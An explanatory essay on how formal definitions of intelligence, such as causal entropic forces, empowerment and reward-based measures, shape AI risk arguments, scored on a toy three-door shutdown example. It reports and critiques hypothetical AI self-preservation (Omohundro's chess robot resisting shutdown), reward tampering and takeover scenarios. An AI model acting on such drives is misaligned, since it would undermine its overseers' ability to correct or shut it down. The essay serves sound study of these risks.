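# How formal definitions of intelligence shape which AI threat models seem plausible

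## What is a formal definition of intelligence, and why would a risk argument depend on one?

A formal definition of intelligence is a mathematical rule that takes a description of a system or its situation and returns a number. Researchers want such a rule because tests made for people do not carry over well to machines. An IQ score places a person relative to a larger group of people. Legg and Hutter (2007) argue in *Universal Intelligence* that a relative score suits machines poorly, because machines may differ in intelligence by many orders of magnitude and their distribution keeps shifting as technology advances.

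No formal definition of intelligence is generally accepted, and the proposed definitions have different implications for how dangerous an intelligent machine would be. Alex Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, defines intelligence as a process that keeps as many futures open as it can. In a talk transcribed on Amara, he concluded that the urge to control all possible futures is more basic than intelligence, which may grow out of it. If he is right, an intelligent machine seeks control by definition. In *What is Intelligence?* (2025), Google vice-president Blaise Agüera y Arcas equates intelligence with prediction. A machine can predict the weather or the next word of a sentence without seeking anything, so under this definition even a very intelligent machine need not seek control.

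A definition of intelligence affects which claims people have to defend openly when they argue about AI risk, and which they assume without noticing when they call a system "intelligent". The arguments considered here are threat models, which specify how an AI system could cause serious harm, including the properties it must have and the steps that lead to the harm. Many of them depend on power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep the ability to bring about many different outcomes, including by avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. Power-seeking in this sense doesn't require a desire to dominate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, describes it as a preference for keeping options open, whatever the system's goal.

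### Agents, environments and information

Most of the definitions use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from a signal of success. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is everything it acts on. After each action, the agent receives an observation from the environment and, in some definitions, a reward, which is a number for how good the agent's current situation is.

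Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a small game. A player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the guesses 0, 1 and 2 are the actions, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is one dollar or nothing. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probabilities of its possible next actions, for every possible history. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess 1 every time, which wins half the rounds on average. With biased coins, a policy that keeps count and adapts may do better. Legg and Hutter treat the agent as nothing more than its policy, so its inner workings don't matter, and both a person pressing buttons and a program that prints the digits of a fixed number count as agents.

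In information theory, entropy measures how spread out probability is over a set of possibilities. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Entropy is zero when only one outcome is possible and log₂ *n* bits when *n* outcomes are equally likely. In the coin game, the number of heads is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so its entropy is ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits.

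Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The player's guess has no effect on the coins, so the mutual information between the guess and the number of heads is zero. Suppose instead that the player laid the coins down by hand and chose each of the three results equally often. Knowing the choice would then remove all uncertainty about the result, so the mutual information would be log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The entropy of the result is nearly the same in both games, but the player controls the result only in the second. A definition built on entropy can therefore give a different answer from one built on mutual information, even when both look like ways of counting options.

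### Three families of definition

Option-preservation definitions equate intelligence with keeping many futures reachable. The main examples are the causal entropic force, which Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) proposed in *Causal Entropic Forces* and which pushes a system towards states with a greater variety of future paths, and empowerment, the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could transmit to its own later observations. Reward definitions equate intelligence with earning reward across many environments, as in Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence and in AIXI, Hutter's ideal but uncomputable agent. Prediction definitions equate it with anticipating or compressing data. This is an idea behind the Hutter Prize, whose organisers write on the page *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* that compressing well is closely related to acting intelligently. François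 Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) reviews six candidates, including IQ tests and complex problem-solving.

The families of definitions differ over whether a system needs a goal to count as intelligent. Legg and Hutter considered an agent that is intelligent "in an abstract sense" but has no objective to apply its intelligence to. They set this case aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. That was reasonable for designing a test, but anyone who uses their definition in an argument about risk also assumes that an intelligent system pursues goals.

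### Instrumental convergence and orthogonality

The classic arguments about power-seeking rest on two theses, and both lean on a particular idea of what intelligence is.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. In a 2008 talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play chess when it is turned off, so shutdown is a very bad outcome by its own standard, and the robot will act to prevent it. It will also try to get more computing power, because that would make it play better.

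Near the start of that talk, Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, so his definition includes goals from the start. He also gave a reason to expect those goals to become more consistent over time. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste its resources, and other agents can exploit it. He argued that a system able to rewrite itself would remove such flaws and end up behaving as though it maximised a single consistent measure of value, which economists call expected utility. Philosophers have since questioned that step. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes expected-utility maximisation for his proofs but says he is sceptical of the argument that optimisation must produce it.

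The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the two theses their standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even an agent with a modest goal may keep using resources. One that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then go on using resources to check the count, as long as checking didn't take away anything else it cares about. Bostrom adds that an agent without an easy way to expand, or one whose rivals already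 hold the resources, may find that acquiring more is not worth the effort.

The orthogonality thesis is easy to accept once one sees that by intelligence Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A search for the best plan can serve any goal, so having this skill doesn't determine what an agent's goal is. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom allows that such a man may be irrational but argues that he need not be unintelligent.

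According to Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) in *Artificial Intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for means-ends skill but argue that a machine able to threaten humanity would need a richer intelligence, including the ability to reflect on its own goals and revise them. They say a machine with that ability would not keep just any goal. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way. This reply counts against the claim that dangerous agents must be reflective, but it leaves open how a truly reflective agent would behave. Much of the dispute is about which ability the word "intelligence" refers to.

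Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that instrumental convergence also has a gap. Bostrom writes that certain things would help agents reach their goals, "implying" that agents will pursue those things, but the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe must also show that agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. The bank example works well for agents whose values restrain one another, but it does little to reassure anyone about Bostrom's machine that cares only about calculating the digits of pi. The size of the gap therefore depends on what goals AI systems actually have.

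Bales and colleagues point out that both theses also assume AI systems have goals. Eric Drexler has argued that advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind is possible and desirable, and Tarsney calls it far from obvious that a system with great cognitive abilities must be an agent.

### Four threat models

The best-known threat model is takeover by a goal-directed agent. It assumes a system with goals that people would not endorse and enough ability to act on them. The system pursues survival and resources as means to those goals, comes into conflict with humans over the resources, and wins. Bales and colleagues say it might win by being far more capable than people, by running as a very large number of cooperating copies, or because people hand it control of useful things such as military drones. Developers might deploy it anyway because of pressure from competitors or because it behaved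 well during testing. Tarsney notes a further premise that nobody can be very confident, before deployment, that training has removed the tendency.

A second threat model is tampering with reward. If the designers of Omohundro's chess robot told it to maximize an internal register that counts its wins, it could increase the number directly, without playing chess. To tamper in this way, a system must value the signal rather than the events the signal should track, and it must be able to change the signal. The result is a useless chess robot, which becomes dangerous if it also acts to keep people from correcting the register or shutting it down.

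In a third threat model, a system expands because it wants options for their own sake. Wissner-Gross drew this consequence himself in an io9 interview, *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*. He suggested redefining artificial general intelligence as the effect of a process that tries to avoid confinement. He also described an early simulation in which an agent on a pogo stick, under artificial pressure to keep futures open, bounced in a pattern that broke the simulation. Asked whether such a system would be friendly, he said there was no universal answer yet, and that cooperation could emerge where it opened more futures than competition did. Bales and colleagues mention a more ordinary way a system could come to seek power for its own sake. People might deliberately give it power as a goal, in which case the danger would not depend on instrumental convergence.

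The last is harm through a predictor, a system that only outputs forecasts or likely continuations of data. The predictor needs no goal. Harm comes through people who act on its output, forecasts that alter what they forecast (a prediction of a bank run can start one), or developers who build an agent around it. Tarsney describes this last route, in which a user states an objective, a language model drafts a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and feeds the results back to the model.

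### Built in, derived or absent

Power-seeking can relate to a definition of intelligence in three ways. It is built in if it is part of what the definition scores, so that a system that gave up its options would count as less intelligent for that reason alone. It is derived if it follows from the definition only with added assumptions. It is absent if it has no place in the definition.

Omohundro's chess robot is an example of a derivation. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces the case for self-protection to a single conditional: if the goal is to play good chess, and being off means no chess, then the robot should try to stay on. The argument relies on unstated assumptions. The robot's goal must extend into the future, the robot must be able to foresee its shutdown, and it must have a way to prevent the shutdown that doesn't sacrifice more than it gains. A robot whose goal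 covers only the present game, and which expects its owner to switch it off afterwards, has no reason to resist. A "derived" conclusion may therefore need anything from one harmless assumption to several doubtful ones.

Systems that meet a definition of intelligence that leaves out preferences aren't necessarily safe. Agüera y Arcas himself said in an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab that the reason to have a brain is to predict what would follow from one's own possible actions and to pick the better future. Picking the better future requires a preference as well as prediction, and more control might help the system satisfy that preference.

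### Scores and aims

A chess rating measures an agent, the player. The number of legal moves open to White measures a situation, since it depends on the position on the board and is the same for a grandmaster as for a beginner. Checkmate is an objective, which the player tries to bring about.

The same formula can serve in more than one of these roles. A programmer could turn a measure of a chess position into an objective by writing an engine that always picks the move leaving it the most legal moves next turn. Strong players also tend to have mobile pieces, but mobility is not their objective, since they give it up when doing so wins the game. Similarly, a high score on a measure of intelligence does not show that a system is trying to raise the score. An argument that moves from "intelligent agents have many options" to "intelligent agents want many options" treats a measure as an objective,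 and that step needs a justification.

### The three-door example

A toy world lets us compare the definitions on the same case. An agent starts in front of three doors and must choose one. Door A leads to a single state, *off*, where the agent remains. Door B leads to a room of two states, and door C to a room of four. At each step inside a room, the agent can move to any state in that room or stay where it is. Its moves always succeed, and it can see which state it is in. It can never leave the room.

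Door A represents shutdown, and the difference between doors B and C represents a difference in resources or freedom of movement. Nobody else lives in this world, so an agent that chooses door C deprives no one of anything. The example can show whether a definition favours power, but not whether an agent would pursue power far enough to cause the catastrophe Thorstad has in mind.

The set-up also omits rewards, a time horizon and any data to predict. Each definition has to specify its own, and these may affect the choice of door.

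## Do causal entropic forces make control over the future the source of intelligence?

Wissner-Gross and Freer's definition requires only a way to count futures and a time horizon, without any rewards or data. It builds on the entropic force, a standard idea in physics. A stretched rubber band pulls back mostly because its long molecules have many more ways to lie crumpled than straight, and random jostling moves them towards the more numerous arrangements. Physicists write this force as temperature multiplied by the gradient of the entropy, which gives the direction in which entropy rises fastest and how steeply it rises.

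Wissner-Gross and Freer count paths instead of arrangements. A path is everything the system does from now until the horizon. They define the causal path entropy of a present state *X* as

*S*(*X*, *τ*) = −*k* ∑ *p*(path | *X*) ln *p*(path | *X*)

Here *τ* is the horizon, and *p*(path | *X*) is the probability that the system, starting from *X* and jostled by its surroundings, follows a particular path. The sum covers every possible path (the original uses an integral, because the paths are continuous). Boltzmann's constant, *k*, puts the answer in physical units. Without it, and with logarithms to base 2, the answer is in bits. The causal entropic force is then

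*F*(*X*, *τ*) = *T* ∇*S*(*X*, *τ*)

where ∇ stands for the gradient. No thermometer could measure the "causal path temperature" *T*, which simply sets how hard the force pushes. In the simulated version, random kicks jostle the system, and the force is an average of the possible next kicks, weighted by the variety of long-term paths that each one opens. The force disappears if the horizon shrinks to zero, if everything is deterministic, or if the dynamics are the same everywhere, so that no place offers better prospects than another.

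### The four simulations

The simplest simulation put a particle in a two-dimensional box. The force pushed the particle to the centre, the point farthest from the walls. Under ordinary diffusion, the particle's average position would drift towards the middle, but its most likely position would stay where it started.

The second simulation used a cart with a pole hinged to it, a standard exercise in control engineering. The force acted only on the cart, and the cart swung the pole up from hanging straight down and kept it balanced. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that an upright pole can easily reach any other angle, so balancing it keeps more paths open. A whirling pole would also pass through every angle, but it would mostly spin in one direction.

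They based the third simulation on tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows. A large disk, representing the animal, was too big to enter a tube that held a small disk. A second small disk lay outside. The large disk knocked the loose one into the tube, where it hit the trapped disk and released it. The formula counts the variety of paths for everything in the simulated world, including objects the force doesn't act on, so freeing the trapped disk raised the total.

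The fourth imitated a test in which two animals must pull opposite ends of a rope at the same time to get food. Two disks sat in separate compartments, each under its own force and each with a light "handle" disk. A string joined the handles and ran around a bar that carried a third disk. The two disks lined up, pushed down on the handles together and brought the third disk within reach.

For this last puzzle, Wissner-Gross and Freer picked masses and drag forces that made pulling together work much better than pulling alone or out of step, so cooperation was the way to open up futures. They also placed the disks unevenly, which made the puzzle harder because success needed good timing. If obstructing the other disk had opened up more futures, the same force would presumably have produced obstruction.

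In every simulation, Wissner-Gross and Freer chose which objects the force would act on and set its strength and time horizon. The interesting behaviour appeared when the force was strong enough to overcome the system's ordinary dynamics and the horizon was long enough. For the cart, the horizon had to be longer than the time the pole takes to swing through a half circle. The science writer Philip Ball (2013) noted that there is no real reason for this force to act on the particles, and that the researchers simply imposed it. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that evolution could favour creatures that behave as if the force acted on them, because they would adapt better to change.

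They also supplied the foresight. Finding which way the force points requires knowing what would happen along each path, and the software calculated this from the laws of the toy world. The disks learned nothing. The paper proposes that a real agent could estimate the force by sampling futures from a learned model of its world. But the theory doesn't explain how the agent learns that model, which is arguably the hard part of being intelligent.

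### Scoring the three doors

We can score the three-door example using a horizon of three steps, counted after the agent goes through a door. The agent moves at random, with every state in its room equally likely at each step.

| Door | Possible paths over three steps | Path entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A (off) | 1 | 0 bits |
| B (two states) | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 3 bits |
| C (four states) | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | 6 bits |

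A world made of separate states has no gradient, so we compare the scores behind the doors. The force points to C, although nobody has given the agent a goal. How reliably the agent picks C depends on the strength of the force. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (Mann and Garnett, 2014) describes the theory as making the probability of each next state proportional to the number of paths it opens. Out of 73 choices under that rule, the agent would on average pick C 64 times, B eight times and the off state once.

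Power-seeking is therefore part of this definition of intelligence. An agent that switches itself off by going through door A does worse by the definition, whatever it achieves by doing so.

Path entropy, like the entropy in the coin game, doesn't measure control, even though Wissner-Gross describes the theory in those terms. If a wind behind door C blew the agent to one of the four states at random, no matter what the agent tried to do, the path entropy would still be 6 bits.

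### What Wissner-Gross concluded about AI

In his 2013 talk *An equation for intelligence*, Wissner-Gross called his formula the closest thing to an *E* = *mc*² for intelligence that he had seen. He argued from it that the urge for control comes before intelligence and that intelligent machines may resist confinement. He also told io9 that an AI able to rewrite itself might conceivably drift towards maximising its future possibilities, whatever it was like at first.

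The simulations don't support the claim that the urge for control comes before intelligence. They combine an urge to keep futures open with a perfect ability to foresee them. The urge couldn't guide behavior without this foresight, which is already much of what people mean by intelligence.

The claim about self-improvement faces a different problem. If Omohundro's chess robot could rewrite itself, it would have a reason to become better at chess, but no reason to start valuing options for their own sake, because it would then sometimes give up a win to keep a game going.

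Wissner-Gross also cited programs that play the board game Go, which had begun to beat strong human players. The 2013 paper describes them as maximising the number of game states they can still reach. In the io9 interview, he said the best move is the one that keeps the greatest fraction of possible wins. This second rule differs from the first because a program can only count wins if someone has defined a win, so the success of Go programs is better evidence for definitions based on reward.

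He later took a milder view. In *Engines Of Freedom*, a 2015 essay published by Edge, he argued that destructive behaviour would be unintelligent because destruction is hard to reverse and so reduces future freedom. For safety, he still recommended that designers consider building machines to maximise humanity's freedom instead of the machines' own.

The argument about destruction is weak. Destroying something removes the futures that depended on it, but may open others, as clearing a forest does for a farmer. Nor does the formula ensure that people would be safe. It counts variety in the whole world, and people add a lot of it, but so does a cloud of gas, and nothing in the formula favours people over gas. His recommendation to maximise human freedom makes more sense, though it adds a goal that the original theory was supposed to do without.

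### Does the force exist in the simulations?

The physicist Hilbert Kappen raised a more basic problem in *Comment* (2018), arguing that the causal entropic force should be zero in the examples that Wissner-Gross and Freer used to demonstrate it.

Kappen divides time into short steps. The entropy of a whole path is then the sum of the entropies of its steps, and the entropy of each step depends only on how large the random kicks are at that point. If the kicks are equally large everywhere, as they were in these simulations, every starting state has the same path entropy, so the gradient and the force are both zero.

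Suppose someone walking over hilly ground tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to lean left or right. The slope also pushes them, which changes where the possible paths lead but not how many there are. Three tosses give eight equally likely paths, or 3 bits, whether the person is on a hilltop or in a valley.

According to Kappen, the theory still fails if the steps are made infinitely short, because the path entropy then becomes infinite. Comparing the system with a reference system can give a finite answer, but Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify which reference system to use.

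One reply is that the walls make some places different from others. Wissner-Gross and Freer say they confined their systems to a bounded region for this reason, and their derivation gives zero probability to any path that leaves the region. Kappen answers that walls would matter if they absorbed whatever hit them. But in the simulations, objects bounce off the walls elastically, and a path that bounces is a mirror image of one that would have continued through the wall.

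Kappen allows one exception, which is when the calculation leaves out some of the moving parts. One can then no longer simply add up the steps, which might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles but would not explain the particle or the cart. A programmer who tried to rebuild Wissner-Gross and Freer's particle-in-a-box experiment also reports that the new code can't reproduce it reliably, though the code may be at fault.

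This objection doesn't undermine the three-door scores, because the rooms differ in randomness. Each step adds nothing behind door A, 1 bit behind door B and 2 bits behind door C. So the definition does favour places with more options, if the world already has places that differ in this way. Kappen's argument casts doubt on whether the definition explains what the disks and the cart did.

A second comment matters less here because it is largely a dispute about who was first. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702*, matches the main equations with equations from a 2004 model of an elastic body, and calls the claim about path diversity "only partially true" because such relations can be derived another way. Still, if similar equations describe tension in an elastic body, satisfying them can't be enough to make something intelligent.

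### Goals that close options

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the theory in the *New Yorker* in 2013. According to *Stuck in the middle again* (Ball, 2013), they objected that the physics was "made up", since real particles don't behave this way, and that Wissner-Gross claimed too much for the theory. Ball defended the physics because physicists often learn something by asking what would happen under a rule that nature doesn't follow. But he came to agree with much of the second objection after watching a promotional video for Entropica, the simulation software.

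Ball wondered whether Entropica had really made money by trading stocks, as the video said. The narration in Wissner-Gross's talk describes a simulated stock that moved within a range. Buying low and selling high suits such a stock by design, so the result is weak evidence about real markets.

For AI risk, a more important objection is that reaching a goal often means giving up options. Checkmate leaves the winner no more moves. A person who signs a ten-year lease gives up other homes, and a robot that finishes its only job may no longer need to stay on.

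Wissner-Gross's answer to this is that intelligent agents close options in the short term to have more in the long term. In the talk, he compared pursuing a goal to going through a tunnel to reach many places on the other side, or to making an investment that ties up money now to produce more later. Winning a chess game, for example, may bring benefits outside the game.

A fourth door shows that this can work. Suppose door D leads to a corridor with no choices for two steps, then to a room of sixteen states where each step adds 4 bits. Over three steps, D scores 4 bits and C scores 6, so the force points to C. Over five steps, D scores 12 bits and C scores 10, so the agent accepts the corridor.

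The answer covers intermediate goals but not final ones. If a task's only goal is to shut a machine down safely, no horizon makes door A score above zero. And if we can explain any option-closing act by claiming that it opens more options later, somewhere outside the model, the theory no longer predicts which acts an intelligent agent will choose.

### The maximum-occupancy principle

A later theory keeps the central idea but describes an agent that chooses its actions. The maximum-occupancy principle, which Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, set out, holds that agents act so as to take as wide a variety of paths as possible. The value of a state is the expected total, over all future steps, of

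*γᵗ* [*α* × (entropy of the agent's action) + *β* × (entropy of the next state, given that action)]

where *t* is the number of steps ahead and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The weights *α* and *β* set how much variety in actions and in outcomes matters. The agent picks the policy that makes this total as large as possible.

Under this principle, an animal eats because food gives it the energy to keep moving in varied ways, whereas in most theories it explores because exploring helps it find food. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this in a simulated world of four rooms with a food source in each. Their agent lost one unit of energy at every step and gained ten at a food source. It ranged widely over the rooms, although they gave it no reward for eating.

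Death has a value of zero in this theory, because a dead agent has only one action left forever. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that their framework therefore "implicitly incorporates a survival instinct". Avoiding shutdown is built in here too, but the theory implies that agents will gather resources only in worlds where acting uses them up.

In the three-door example, if only the variety of actions counts (*α* = 1, *β* = 0) and *γ* is 0.9, the off state is worth 0 bits, room B 10 bits and room C 20 bits. The formula for the best policy then gives the agent about a 99.8% chance of choosing C and about a four-in-a-million chance of choosing the off door. The off door keeps some probability because variety in this choice counts too.

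Agents that value open futures can still behave differently. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, placed agents in a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners. An agent could find out whether a source was empty only by going there. Occupancy-maximising agents travelled between the sources. Agents that maximised empowerment mostly stayed near one source, as did agents built on active inference, a theory related to the free energy principle. A machine that "keeps its options open" might therefore roam widely or guard one secure position, depending on how its designers measure options.

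Kiefer (2025) argues in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that maximising entropy produces purposeful behaviour only under a constraint, such as staying alive. In technical terms, the agent's observations must keep fitting its model of the kind of thing it is. An animal, for example, expects to be warm and fed. Kiefer thinks the maximum-occupancy principle implicitly contains such a constraint in how it divides the world into an agent's states and actions.

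The definition needs a constraint because a preference for entropy alone gives no reason to stay alive. When an animal dies and decays, its molecules scatter into a huge variety of arrangements. Or suppose the machine behind door A is off, but its memory flips at random among four patterns at each step. If we count those patterns as states, shutdown has a path entropy of 6 bits, as much as door C, and the force no longer pushes the agent away from shutdown. The definition always favours more futures, so whether it favours survival depends on whether the modeller treats shutdown as the end of them.

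### A definition or a heuristic?

If causal entropy were a good definition of intelligence, then systems driven by it would be intelligent, and intelligent systems would generally act to increase it. Even if we ignore Kappen's objection, the simulations are relevant only to the first claim. They show a few toy systems doing things that look clever when the experimenters supply both the drive and the foresight. To test the second claim, researchers would have to check whether systems that everyone agrees are intelligent keep their options open when doing so conflicts with their goals.

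*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) offers a rival definition that is almost the opposite. Under this definition, an intelligent system uses a model of the world that includes itself to make some futures more likely than they would otherwise be and others less likely. An archer who hits the target every time does well by this standard because few of the arrow's possible paths remain likely, whereas path entropy would favour an archer whose arrows landed all over the field.

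The idea has been more successful for modelling groups. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) applies it to a population of agents that wander at random on a grid. Mann and Garnett use it to predict how groups make decisions. In their simplest case, eight agents choose between two doors. One door leads to four further options and the other to one, but the agents don't know which is which. Their formula gives about a 17% chance that all eight choose the same door, compared with less than 1% if each chose independently at random. They treat the principle as describing an observer's uncertainty about what the agents will eventually do, and say that the agents are not actively trying to maximise entropy.

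The evidence supports keeping options open as a heuristic more than as a definition of intelligence. It is a good rule when an agent doesn't yet know what it will need, but not when the agent knows what it wants and can get it by giving up other options. A system's intelligence is therefore not enough to support the threat model in which it expands for the sake of having options. There must also be reason to think that its designers gave it that aim, that training produced the aim, or that its other goals make more options useful.

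## Does empowerment measure how intelligent an agent is or how much power it has?

Path entropy can be high in a room where wind causes all the movement. Empowerment, an older measure, counts possible futures only to the extent that the agent's own actions decide between them. The computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* (2005) as an alternative to utility functions, which score outcomes for an artificial agent. Someone has to design a utility function for each task and keep adjusting it. Klyubin and colleagues wanted one function that would suit anything with sensors and a way to act. Empowerment is meant to capture the greater range of options shared by a bacterium surrounded by sugar, a high-ranking chimpanzee and a person with savings.

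Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes even with no wine in the house, and they wouldn't work out how a corkscrew might affect the rest of their lives. Salge and his co-authors suggest that people rely on a general preference for being prepared. Empowerment puts a number on preparedness:

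*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S′*)

Here *s* is the present situation, *A* is the agent's next action (or a planned series of actions), *S′* is what its sensors register afterwards, and *I* is mutual information. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the agent might choose its actions. Engineers use the same formula to calculate the most information a noisy telephone line can carry, called its capacity. In empowerment, the agent's actions are the signals sent, and its later sensor readings are the signals received.

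Empowerment uses the maximum because an agent's usual behavior may not show everything it can do. In the coin game, a player who places the coins by hand and always chooses two heads sends no information. The player could still have chosen any of the three results, so the empowerment remains 1.58 bits.

### Scoring the three doors

The formula is simpler when every action has one certain result. Knowing the action then removes all uncertainty about the result, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the result, which is highest when all reachable results are equally likely. Salge and colleagues show that empowerment in such a world is the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach.

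| Door | States the agent can reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| A (off) | 1 | 0 bits |
| B (two states) | 2 | 1 bit |
| C (four states) | 4 | 2 bits |

The order is the same as for path entropy, but these scores don't grow with the horizon. After a hundred steps in room C, the agent is still in one of four states, however many routes it could have taken. The difference is clearer in the maze that Klyubin and colleagues used to introduce the measure, where the agent can move to one of four neighbouring squares or stay put at each step. Five steps allow 3,125 different sequences. From a square on open ground, those sequences lead to only 61 squares, which gives about 5.9 bits. From the end of a long blind corridor, they lead to only six, or about 2.6 bits.

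Suppose that wind behind door C overrides half of the agent's moves and drops it in one of the four states at random. The agent then reaches its intended state with probability 5/8 and each of the other states with probability 1/8. Knowing its action still leaves 1.55 bits of uncertainty about where it lands, so its empowerment falls to 0.45 bits, and door B becomes the better choice.

The agent must also be able to notice its effects. An agent in room C that can't see which state it is in has no empowerment. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Jacob Cannell, 2022) describes a loophole that this requirement creates. In a world made of text, a command that echoes whatever the agent types would give it nearly the highest possible score, and a mirror would do something similar for a robot. Many researchers therefore measure the effect of actions on the state of the world instead of on the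 agent's sensors.

The rules of the example force the agent to pick a door. If it could wait outside instead, it could end up in any of eight states after two steps: outside, off, the two states of room B or the four of room C. Its empowerment over two steps would be 3 bits, more than it would have behind any door. An agent that always moved to the state with the most empowerment would therefore stay outside forever.

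### What an agent could do and what it does

In room C, the mix of actions that reaches the maximum picks each state a quarter of the time. An agent that behaved that way would wander at random. Salge and colleagues point out that an empowerment-driven agent instead works out how much empowerment it would have after each available action and takes the action with the highest figure. The random mix is used only to calculate the score. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, say that this mix "has no natural interpretation" as a way of behaving.

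A fool and a genius with identical bodies in room C both have 2 bits of empowerment, because the formula uses only the possible actions, the sensors and how the world responds, and not how well the agent chooses. Legg and Hutter do almost the reverse, treating the agent as nothing more than its policy. In a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) write that empowerment "reflects the properties of the apparatus", by which they mean the sensors, the means of acting and the surroundings that connect them.

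*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026), which tries to measure intelligence in physical terms, also treats empowerment as a property of the connection between a body and its environment. Takahashi and Hayashi say empowerment isn't meant to score a particular controller, which may achieve less than the body allows. They therefore use one score for the information a system learns about its environment per joule of energy and another for its empowerment per joule. A powerful excavator with a poor driver could score well on empowerment and badly on learning.

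Cannell gives an example of how far empowerment can differ from ability. Some sequence of keystrokes, of reasonable length, would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. You could physically type it, so a literal calculation of empowerment counts the money as already yours, even though nobody can work out which keys to press. He suggests counting only the actions that an agent could feasibly compute. That would be sensible, but the genius could then score higher than the fool, and the measure would mix the power of a situation with the agent's intelligence.

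Empowerment, as defined, measures how much power a situation gives an agent, much like counting the legal moves in a chess position. It doesn't measure how intelligent the agent is or what it wants.

That changes when someone makes the measure an agent's objective. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with death, so an agent that maximises its empowerment avoids death and, for the same reason, avoids door A. Such an agent seeks power by design. They also acknowledge that it won't go to the state you want it to reach if that state is not highly empowered. The objective alone doesn't make an agent intelligent. The agent needs to know how its world works before it can compare situations, and empowerment gives it no direct incentive to explore. As with the causal entropic force, much of the intelligence is in the agent's model of its world.

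Salge and colleagues describe the hypothesis that evolution has produced organisms that behave as if they were maximising empowerment when they have no specific goals. They say there is not yet a conclusive argument for it. Even if the hypothesis is true, it is much weaker than Wissner-Gross's claim that the urge to control comes before intelligence, because it only describes how organisms behave in the absence of specific goals.

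### Several agents that each want their own options

An agent alone in a maze has no other agents to take power from. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) studies several agents that share a world, each maximising its own empowerment. Each agent treats the others' actions as noise that interferes with its own. A program adjusts the agents' mixes of trial actions until no agent could gain empowerment by changing only its own mix. The agents then act to raise the resulting empowerment scores.

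In the smaller experiment, two agents each controlled a pendulum, with an elastic tendon joining the tips. Each agent could apply a twisting force only at its own hinge and sense only its own pendulum's angle. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing its pendulum upright and hold it there, while the tendon restrained the weaker agent's pendulum. When their strengths were similar, both could get their pendulums upright together, although each generally had less empowerment than when one agent dominated. Very weak agents never got their pendulums upright.

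The larger experiment used a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn the way their neighbours were heading. Normally such a flock soon settles on one direction, and the individual agents lose much of their ability to steer. When each agent maximised its empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and the agents kept more control over their headings. Shah and colleagues compare this with earlier work in which agents that maximised the number of different views they could reach formed a single, aligned flock. Both objectives reward agents for keeping their options open, but they produced opposite social behaviour, partly because the agents sensed different things.

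None of these agents was hostile, and their goals conflicted only because each was trying to increase its own options. Whether the pendulums cooperated or one dominated depended on their relative strength. This fits the concern about a machine that values its own options and is far stronger than the people around it. But it is weak evidence about people, who, unlike pendulums, can bargain, make laws and form alliances.

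### Whose options count?

An agent can also maximise another agent's empowerment instead of its own. When Shah and colleagues had the right-hand agent do this for the left-hand agent, the left pendulum got upright in many more cases, including some where it was too weak to do so alone.

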